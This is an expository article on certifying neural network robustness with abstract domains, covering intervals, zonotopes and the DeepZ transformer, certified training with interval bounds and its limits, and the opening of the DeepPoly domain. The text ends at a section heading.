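# Certifying neural networks with abstract domains: from intervals and DeepPoly to exact relaxations for simplex inputs

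## What certifying a network means, and how abstract interpretation does it

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the brightness of each pixel in an image into a score for each possible label. Engineers fit this function to examples instead of writing it by hand. Even when a network is highly accurate on test images, a slight change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network switch to a wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Certification, also called verification, aims to rule out such examples by proving that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region, including inputs nobody has tested.

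Abstract interpretation is one way to obtain such proofs. It encloses the region in a simple shape, such as a box, pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks the property on the resulting shape.

### The network and the property

The networks in question alternate two kinds of operation. An affine layer gives each neuron a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and an activation function then acts on each neuron separately. With weights Wᵢ and constants bᵢ for layer i, and starting from the input x₀ = x, the computation is

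zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  xᵢ = σ(zᵢ).

The usual activation σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer normally has no ReLU. Its outputs are the scores, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that full correctness is an unrealistic target for proof, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Verifiers instead check narrower properties, which require the output to meet one condition whenever the input meets another. For example, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft might have to keep the score for taking no action below 1,500 whenever a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away from a fast-moving aircraft. The network recommends the action with the lowest score.

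The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Fix an input x with correct label t and a region around it. The network N is locally robust there if the correct label outscores every other label throughout the region:

Nₜ(x′) − Nⱼ(x′) > 0 for every label j ≠ t and every x′ in the region.

For a classifier of the ten handwritten digits, this gives nine inequalities, each requiring the difference between two output scores to be positive. Each difference is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so a verifier can add it as one more affine layer and then only needs to find a lower bound above zero.

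The region is usually a ball of some radius ε in a chosen norm. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines it for all ℓp norms, of which two matter here. The ℓ∞ ball is a box containing every x′ whose largest single change, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, is at most ε, so all pixels may change at once, each by a little. The ℓ1 ball contains every x′ whose changes add up to at most ε, that is, Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, so an attacker may change one pixel by the full ε or spread the change over many. Simplex-shaped regions, which are closely related to the ℓ1 ball, have their own exact relaxation, described in a later section. A certificate for either ball guarantees nothing about an image that a drip of ink or a rotation takes outside it, so somebody has to choose in advance which changes are worth ruling out.

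### Why testing fails and exact answers are expensive

Running the network on every image in the region is infeasible. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) notes that allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) considers a picture of an 8 in which only the 84 brightest pixels may become brighter, and counts more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ variants in 64-bit arithmetic. Attacks search the region more selectively, usually by following the gradient of the network's error towards a wrong label. A single counterexample refutes the property, but an attack that finds none does not prove it, because the search may have missed one.

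Exact reasoning is possible in principle. If every ReLU keeps the same state, on or off, the network is a single affine function, and linear programming (an efficient way to optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints) can decide the property for that pattern of states. But k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021) show in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the search for a counterexample is in the class NP, because a correct guess of the on/off pattern is quick to check, and that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Without such a bound, it is as hard as any problem in NP, even for one layer and a single output.

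The hardness proof works by building logical formulas out of neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had already claimed the result, but their device for forcing a real-valued input to act as a true-or-false variable did not work. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. Once the inputs behave as Boolean variables, a few more neurons express "and", "or" and "not", and finding an input with the required output amounts to solving the formula.

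Later papers ruled out several apparent ways to make exact verification easier. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is affine. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that enumerating these regions one by one is essentially the best method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical formulas are to solve. Making the network narrow does not by itself help either, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). Soltanalian (2026), in the single-author technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to all the weights leave the worst cases hard. These results concern worst cases, and Soltanalian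 notes that typical trained networks need not be hard. Exact verifiers succeed on some useful networks, but none can be expected to be fast on every network, so a method meant for large networks has to compromise in some way.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published it in 1977 as a framework for analysing computer programs without running them, and a year later Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs used polyhedra to find linear relations among a program's variables. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tried abstraction on neural networks in 2010. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues built on this work with AI², a system that could analyse networks of practical size. It proved robustness properties for convolutional image classifiers with 53,000 neurons, which no earlier sound analyser could handle. On fully connected networks with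 1,200 neurons or more, it took minutes, while the exact solver Reluplex took hours.

The framework has three ingredients:

- An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can store with finitely many numbers. A single member of the family, say the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, is an abstract element.
- The concretisation γ(a) of an abstract element a is the set of all points that it represents, usually infinitely many.
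- An abstract transformer f# for a layer f takes an abstract element that encloses the layer's inputs and returns one that encloses its outputs.

Write f(S) for the true image of a set S, the set of all f(x) with x in S. The transformer f# is sound if, for every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The computed set always contains the true image, which is the set of outputs that can occur, but it may be larger.

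An example from the AI² paper shows how much the choice of domain matters. The goal is to prove that the first output of f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁ − x₂, x₂) is at least −2 for the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The true first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property holds. Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points in three shapes: a box, a zonotope (a centre-symmetric polytope, which the next section explains) and a general polyhedron.

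| Shape around the four inputs | Whole-number points inside | Computed range of 2x₁ − x₂ | Proves "at least −2"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 | Yes |

The box fails because it contains the corner (0, 3), where 2x₁ − x₂ = −3, although (0, 3) is not one of the inputs. The polyhedron gives the exact range. But general polyhedra can need exponentially many constraints in a network with thousands of neurons, which is why much of the later work is on shapes between boxes and general polyhedra.

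Soundness carries over from single layers to whole networks. Suppose f₁# and f₂# are sound transformers for two successive layers, and let b = f₁#(a). The first transformer guarantees f₁(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(b). Applying f₂ to both sides preserves the inclusion, and the second transformer's guarantee then gives

f₂(f₁(γ(a))) ⊆ f₂(γ(b)) ⊆ γ(f₂#(b)).

So f₁# followed by f₂# is a sound transformer for the two layers together, and the same argument extends to any depth. A verifier starts from an element that encloses the input region, applies each layer's transformer in turn, and obtains an element that encloses every output the network can produce from that region. If every point in that final element satisfies the property, the network is certified. Adding a new kind of layer requires a soundness proof for that layer only.

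Composing sound transformers preserves soundness but can lose precision. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses this problem in quantised networks, which replace real numbers with low-precision integers by rounding each value and then clamping it to a permitted range. Using separate sound transformers for rounding and clamping gives a sound but loose result, because it discards the structure of their combination. Debbas and colleagues therefore derive a single transformer for both steps, which encloses the outputs more tightly.

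### What a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every property that is true. Abstract interpretation with a fixed domain is sound and normally incomplete. A "certified" answer is therefore a proof, as good as one from a complete verifier. But when an incomplete method fails to verify a property, Kwiatkowska and Zhang note, no conclusion follows. The network may really make an error somewhere in the region, or the final shape may violate the property only at spurious points that no input produces, as happened with the box above.

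A user who needs an answer can then run an attack to look for a counterexample, repeat the analysis with a more precise domain, or cut the region into parts and analyse each one. Many complete verifiers take the last approach systematically, splitting the problem into cases until they prove every case or find a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially.

### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

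The box in the example lost precision at an affine step. Zonotopes and polyhedra handle affine layers exactly, so in a ReLU network they need to approximate only at the ReLUs. Suppose the analysis has established that a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output y is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, then y = x. Both cases are affine and can be represented exactly. If l < 0 < u, the input can have either sign, and the graph of the ReLU bends inside the interval. Such a neuron is called unstable, and only unstable neurons require approximation.

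For an unstable neuron the tightest convex set around the graph is a triangle, given by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two bounds follow the two arms of the ReLU. The third is the straight line joining the ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they form the triangle relaxation, which some papers call the Planet relaxation. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is −lu/2. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at x = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the line is y ≤ 0.5x + 1 and the gap is 1. An interval of the same width that lies mostly on one side of zero gives a much smaller gap. For l = −0.1 and u = 3.9, it is below 0.1.

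A neuron from a toy network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows the loss travelling onwards. Its input is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1. Each of the two ReLUs receives values from −2 to 2, so both are unstable and both get the upper line y ≤ 0.5x + 1. Substituting the lines gives

0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 3(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4,

which is at most 7. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that point the first ReLU has input 0 and output 0, while its upper line gives 1, and this accounts for the whole excess. The next layer then has to work with the range up to 7. In a deep network the intervals widen in this way from layer to layer, wider intervals make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds its own gap. Singh and colleagues add a practical complication: keeping both lower inequalities for every neuron can make the number of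 constraints explode, so their domain, DeepPoly, keeps only one of them.

### Verified accuracy and PGD accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate certification on a set of test inputs. They want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the network correctly classifies the input and every point in the region around it. Computing this share exactly generally takes too long, so they compute a lower and an upper bound on it.

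Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier certifies the whole region. Soundness guarantees that each of these inputs really is robust, so verified accuracy cannot exceed the true figure. PGD accuracy comes from the opposite direction. PGD, projected gradient descent, is an attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back into the region whenever it steps outside. PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs on which this search finds no error. Every input that the attack breaks is certainly not robust, while some of those that survive might fall to a better attack. Hence

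verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, PGD finds adversarial examples for 150 of those, and a verifier certifies 620. The true robust accuracy then lies between 62% and 80%, because the other 180 correctly classified images are undecided. The same reasoning applies to a single image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define its maximal safe radius as the largest ε at which the label cannot change. A proof gives a lower bound on this radius, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound.

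A verified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reports 97% for a network with 88,500 hidden units under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. A figure that high shows that the network is robust on most of the tested inputs and that the verifier is precise enough to prove it. A low figure has to be compared with the accuracy under PGD attack. If that is also low, the network is fragile, but if it is high, either the verifier is too coarse or the attack is too weak. When two verifiers run on the same network with the same regions, any difference in verified accuracy is due to the verifiers.

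## Intervals and zonotopes

The box is the abstract domain that requires the least computation for a network. It stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and the resulting analysis is called interval bound propagation (IBP) in the neural network literature. Zonotopes also record how the neurons depend on one another, so they require more computation but are usually more precise.

### Interval transformers

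Suppose the inputs of an affine layer Wx + b lie between l and u, entry by entry. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight at its upper bound. With W⁺ = max(W, 0) for the positive weights and W⁻ = min(W, 0) for the negative ones, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) writes the transformer as

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,  u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

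For the neuron 2x₁ − x₂ over the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, this gives −3 and 3, the range in the previous section's table. The ReLU never decreases, so its transformer maps the bounds l and u to ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same rule covers every other increasing activation.

An equivalent version, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses, works with the centre m = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 of each interval:

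m′ = Wm + b,  r′ = |W|r.

An affine layer therefore requires two matrix products instead of the usual one. Even if the weights are known only to within an interval, as in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for bounding the effect of tampered training data, each operation takes at most four times as much computation as it ordinarily would.

For a single affine neuron over a box, the computed interval is exact. Precision is lost when a later neuron combines two values that depend on the same input. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a minimal example. The function x − x is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1], because the intervals don't record that both values come from the same x. Nearly all neurons in a network layer share inputs. If x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, with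 x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, then x₃ and x₄ both lie between −2 and 2, and the box for the pair is a square of area 16. The pairs that can occur fill only a diamond of area 8. The corner (2, 2), for instance, is impossible because x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, so x₁ would have to be 2.

One remedy, described in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), is to compute each bound by solving an optimisation problem over the preceding layers. This keeps the dependencies but requires solving a separate problem for every bound. Zonotopes keep some of the dependencies without any optimisation.

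### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms:

xⱼ = cⱼ + gⱼ₁e₁ + gⱼ₂e₂ + … + gⱼₚeₚ, with every eₖ between −1 and 1.

All neurons share the noise terms e₁, …, eₚ, but each neuron has its own centre and coefficients. The zonotope is the set of all joint values that the neurons take as the noise terms vary. It is symmetric about its centre because flipping the signs of all the noise terms takes any point to its mirror image through the centre. The lower and upper bounds of neuron j are cⱼ − Σₖ|gⱼₖ| and cⱼ + Σₖ|gⱼₖ|.

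The zonotope around the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in the previous section is

x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂,  x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃.

Both coordinates contain e₁, so they tend to rise and fall together. The zonotope excludes the corner (0, 3), which made the box too loose, because x₁ = 0 forces e₁ = −1, and then x₂ is at most 2. Substituting both expressions into 2x₁ − x₂ gives 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which lies between −2 and 2.

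Affine layers are exact for the same reason. A weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind,

Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b = (Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + b) + Σₖ (Σⱼ wⱼgⱼₖ)eₖ,

and the coefficients of a shared noise term add up or cancel just as the true values do. The expression for x − x is exactly 0. An ℓ∞ ball is also exactly a zonotope, with one noise term per pixel, xᵢ + εeᵢ. The price is that every neuron now carries p coefficients, so an affine layer takes about p times the work of an ordinary evaluation. For an MNIST image p starts at 784.

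### The ReLU transformer of DeepZ

The enclosure of an unstable ReLU must also be a zonotope, so the triangle relaxation cannot be used because a triangle has no centre of symmetry. Singh and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 for DeepZ, the verifier used for the 97% figure in the previous section.

They enclose the graph of the ReLU between l and u in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two parallel sides of slope λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The lower side is y = λx, which touches the graph at the origin. The upper side has to clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). For small slopes the end (u, u) is the obstacle, and for large slopes it is (l, 0). The area of the parallelogram is accordingly

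(1 − λ)·u·(u − l) if λ ≤ u/(u − l),  and  λ·(−l)·(u − l) if λ ≥ u/(u − l).

The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the area is smallest where they meet, at λ = u/(u − l). The upper side then passes through both ends of the graph and coincides with the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The vertical distance between the two sides is −ul/(u − l). DeepZ takes the line halfway between them and covers the distance to either side with a fresh noise term:

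y = λx + μ + μ·e_new,  with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

If the neuron is stable, y is x or 0 and needs no new term. For l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5. The area of the parallelogram is −ul = 4, twice that of the triangle. Setting λ = 0 would discard the dependence on x and leave the box 0 ≤ y ≤ u, whose area here is 8.

AI², which Gehr and colleagues had published earlier the same year, also used zonotopes, but it handled a ReLU like any other branch in a program. It split the zonotope into the part with x ≥ 0 and the part with x < 0, set the output to 0 in the second part, and then joined the two by constructing one zonotope around both. The union of two zonotopes is rarely a zonotope, so the join adds spurious points, and it is slow to compute. DeepZ's rule changes only one neuron's expression, in time proportional to the number of noise terms. Minimising the volume of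 the whole zonotope would be a more natural goal than minimising an area for each neuron, but Singh and colleagues rejected it as too computationally demanding.

The same idea works for the S-shaped activations sigmoid and tanh, which AI² did not support. There the slope is the smaller of the two derivatives at the ends, λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), and

y = λx + ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) + ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))·e_new.

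These functions bend everywhere, so every neuron whose input can vary at all adds a noise term.

### Both domains on one network

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly, their 2019 domain, with a network small enough to analyse by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, with ReLUs x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄);
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆, with ReLUs x₉ = ReLU(x₇) and x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈);
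- the outputs x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀.

The property to prove is that x₁₁ > x₁₂ for all inputs. It is true because x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1, and x₉ is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative.

Intervals are quick to propagate through the network. The first two ReLUs receive values from −2 to 2 and return values from 0 to 2. Adding them gives 0 to 4 for x₇, and subtracting them gives −2 to 2 for x₈. The first output then lies between 1 and 7 and the second between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −1 and 7. The proof fails because this range includes negative values.

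The zonotope starts from x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Both first-layer ReLUs are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so each gets λ = μ = 0.5 and a noise term of its own:

x₅ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃,  x₆ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄.

In the sum e₂ cancels, and in the difference e₁ does:

x₇ = 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄,  x₈ = e₂ + 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄.

The first of these lies between −1 and 3, so its ReLU has λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. The second lies between −2 and 2 and again has λ = μ = 0.5. This gives

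x₉ = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375e₃ + 0.375e₄ + 0.375e₅,
x₁₀ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄ + 0.5e₆.

Subtracting x₁₂ from x₁₁ cancels the contribution of x₁₀ and leaves x₉ + 1 = 2.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375(e₃ + e₄ + e₅). This lies between 0.25 and 4, so the property holds.

| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₅, x₆ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
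| x₇ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 3 |
| x₈ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₉ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −0.75 to 3 |
| x₁₀ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| x₁₁ | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 | −0.25 to 5.5 |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 1 to 3 | −1 to 7 | 0.25 to 4 |

The zonotope's bounds are not always the tightest. Its lower bound on x₇ is −1, although x₇ is a sum of two ReLUs and the intervals correctly give 0. The parallelogram around an unstable ReLU extends below zero on the left, so x₅ and x₆ each appear able to reach −1. DeepPoly bounds x₇ between 0 and 3.

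When the two domains are combined, a tighter range for one neuron can make the final bound worse. If the verifier imports the bound x₇ ≥ 0 from the intervals, the ReLU after x₇ becomes stable and x₉ inherits the expression of x₇. That expression can still reach −1, so the lower bound on the difference falls from 0.25 to 0, which no longer proves the strict inequality. The verifier obtains the true minimum of 1 only if it also keeps the interval bound for x₉.

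Intervals fail here when the verifier bounds x₁₁ and x₁₂ first and then subtracts the bounds. If it instead merges the subtraction into the last affine layer, that layer computes x₉ + 1 directly, and intervals give the difference a range of 1 to 5. Verifiers that use IBP routinely do this, but it recovers the lost dependency only at the last layer.

### What AI² and DeepZ certified in 2018

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI² on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, at ℓ∞ radii from 0.005 to 0.03. AI² was much slower and proved far fewer properties. Fast-Lin, a verifier from the same year that propagates linear bounds, proved as many as DeepZ and took up to 2.5 times as long. But Fast-Lin handled only fully connected ReLU networks, and its bounds did not account for rounding errors.

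The results on larger networks come from the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of ten minutes per run. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The residual network in the table has a connection that skips layers.

| Network | Hidden units | Radius ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| same network type | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
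| same network type | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The times rose with the radius because a larger region makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise term. The time hardly changed for sigmoid and tanh networks, where nearly every neuron adds a noise term regardless of the radius.

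These were strong results for 2018, but all six rows are for networks that Singh and colleagues trained with a system based on DiffAI, which makes abstract bounds part of the training objective. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, trained only against attacks, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at a radius of 0.04, less than half the radius in most of the MNIST rows. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network also trained against attacks was hardly easier to certify than one trained in the ordinary way.

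### Training a network so that intervals suffice

Certified training changes the network, which a verifier normally takes as given, so that a fast verifier can handle it. The training algorithm runs IBP on the region around each training image to obtain a lower bound on every difference between the correct score and another score. It then computes the usual training error as if every difference equalled its lower bound. The result is at least as large as the error at any point of the region, so reducing it also limits the worst-case error. The interval formulas consist of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so gradient descent can use them in the same way as the network's own operations.

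Training with such loose bounds works because their looseness depends on the weights. For two affine layers W₁ and W₂ whose intermediate ReLUs all stay on, a box of radius r produces outputs with true radius |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The IBP radius is larger when positive and negative paths from an input to an output cancel, and otherwise the two are equal. Training against the interval bound penalises this cancellation, which ordinary training would leave in place, so gradient descent finds networks on which intervals are tight, even though they are loose on most networks.

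Baader and colleagues show that IBP's bounds depend on a network's weights, using two small networks that compute the same function. The function falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. On that range, IBP returns the exact bounds, 0 to 1, for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

In practice, tighter relaxations have not trained better networks than intervals. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the success of the loose box as perhaps surprising. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes it to favourable optimisation properties, in that gradient descent makes better progress on the interval objective than on tighter ones. Practitioners usually train with intervals and then certify the finished network with a more precise method. *Position* (2025), in a critical review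 of certified robustness, notes that IBP also has the advantage of applying to more kinds of networks than convex relaxations do.

However, the penalty on cancellation also restricts what the network can learn. Around 2019, the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was 32.04%, a figure Baader and colleagues take from Sven Gowal and others. That network classified only 49.49% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%.

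### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

A gap of that size raises the question whether accurate networks that IBP can certify exist at all. Baader and colleagues proved that they do. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Then some ReLU network n has the following property for every box B in the region. If f ranges from l to u on B, the interval that IBP computes for n satisfies

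[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here the computed bounds are also close to the true range of f, whereas the classical approximation theorems guarantee only that the network's values are close to those of f.

The proof builds the network from horizontal slices of f, each of height δ/2. One subnetwork computes each slice and clips its output, which limits IBP's error on that slice to the slice's height. The subnetworks consist of local bumps on a fine grid, which are constant except in a narrow border, and at most four slices contribute any error for a given box. For f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], five slices give a tolerance of 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], the true range of f is [−2, 2], and IBP computes [−2, 1.2] for the constructed network. The computed upper bound is below the maximum of f because the network only approximates f, but the interval is still a sound bound on the network's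 output.

So for any accurate and robust network, there is another, equally accurate network that IBP can certify almost as well as an exact verifier could certify the original. But the theorem gives no useful limit on the size of that network and no way to train it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites an earlier result showing that converting a given network into such a form is NP-hard in general.

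Mirman and colleagues then proved two results in the opposite direction. The first is that when three points on a line have surrounding regions that touch, no ReLU network of any depth or shape allows IBP to certify all three points on every interval inside their regions, up to the places where the regions meet. In one of the paper's examples, a robust network has to separate the intervals −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3, but IBP returns the same output range, −1 to 1, for all three.

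This impossibility result is compatible with the approximation theorem because it depends on the regions touching. Where two classes meet, the output has to pass through zero, so no positive tolerance is small enough. If there is any gap between the regions, some continuous function equals 1 or −1 on each of them, and the theorem can be applied to it with δ = ½. IBP then certifies the resulting network on all three regions. For deep networks, the impossibility therefore applies only when regions touch.

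The second result allows gaps between the certified regions, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and each needs a certificate of radius α, where α is at most 1. IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points for any network with one hidden layer. That limit is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. The cause is again cancellation. The output must rise and fall repeatedly to match the alternating labels, and in a single layer every turn comes from neurons that stay active for all points further along. Their slopes largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up their absolute values, and the sum grows with every turn. Mirman and colleagues also show that a network with one hidden layer can be robust on such points, so the limit comes from the interval analysis.

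The paper offers these theorems to explain the slow progress of certified training. The connection is plausible but indirect. Practical networks have many layers, and only the theorem about touching regions applies to such networks. Nobody has shown that the classes in an image dataset come that close together. The lack of a good way to find the networks that Baader and colleagues proved to exist would explain the slow progress just as well.

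### Interval-based training in 2025 and 2026

IBP is still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The main change since 2018 is that newer methods no longer train on the full interval bound alone. SABR (2023) uses an attack to find a damaging point in the region and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP (2024) minimises a weighted average of the interval error and the error at an attacked point. Neither objective needs to be a sound bound on the worst case, because a complete verifier provides the guarantee after training. CROWN-IBP (2020), an older variant, bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the final output with linear bounds.

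All these methods have settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against verified accuracy, and papers usually report one setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues instead computed the whole trade-off for each method, keeping every setting that no other setting beats on both measures. They ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark and certified the selected networks with αβ-CROWN, a leading complete verifier.

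On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are the best methods, and careful tuning raised SABR more than one percentage point above its published results on both measures. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both at 1/255. The older methods had suffered most from poor tuning. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained nearly six points of accuracy on unaltered images at 2/255. At the larger radius of 8/255, plain IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the best trade-offs, with modest differences between them. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned the methods by grid search, had already found that they reach about the same verified accuracy at this radius. Progress at large radii has been marginal since interval-based training began.

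Even the published levels are somewhat too high. Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that the numbers would be comparable. When they repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a held-out fifth of the training images, every trade-off curve was strictly worse than its counterpart tuned on the test set. The certificates remain valid, since each is a proof about one image, but the share of new images that such a network would handle is lower than the published figures.

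Certification after training also takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours of computing, and verifying the MTL-IBP networks took 1,311. A limit of 100 seconds cut these totals to 227 and 208 hours and left the trade-off curves unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that the field should aim for networks that can be certified with little computation, which was the original purpose of training with intervals.

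## The DeepPoly domain: two linear bounds for every neuron

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a compromise between zonotopes and general polyhedra. It encloses the network's values in a polyhedron with exactly one lower and one upper linear bound for every neuron, so a network with n neurons has 2n linear constraints.

### The abstract element

The analysis numbers the neurons in the order the network computes them, counting a weighted sum and the ReLU after it as two neurons. For each neuron xᵢ, an abstract element stores a lower linear bound Lᵢ, an upper linear bound Uᵢ, and two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ, which are the neuron's concrete bounds. Each linear bound has the form v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, with its own constant and weights, where the sum runs over earlier neurons only (j < i).

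Only the linear bounds determine which points the element represents:

γ(a) = {x : Lᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every i}.

The linear bounds must imply the concrete ones, so that every point of γ(a) satisfies lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. This condition is the domain's invariant, and every transformer must preserve it. Storing the concrete bounds saves time because a ReLU transformer depends on whether the ReLU's input can change sign, and we can read this from the stored bounds without further computation.

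No neurons come before an input neuron, so its linear bounds are constants, such as −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and the input region is a box. The linear bounds of later neurons capture dependencies between neurons, as shared noise terms do in a zonotope.

### Why each neuron has only one lower bound

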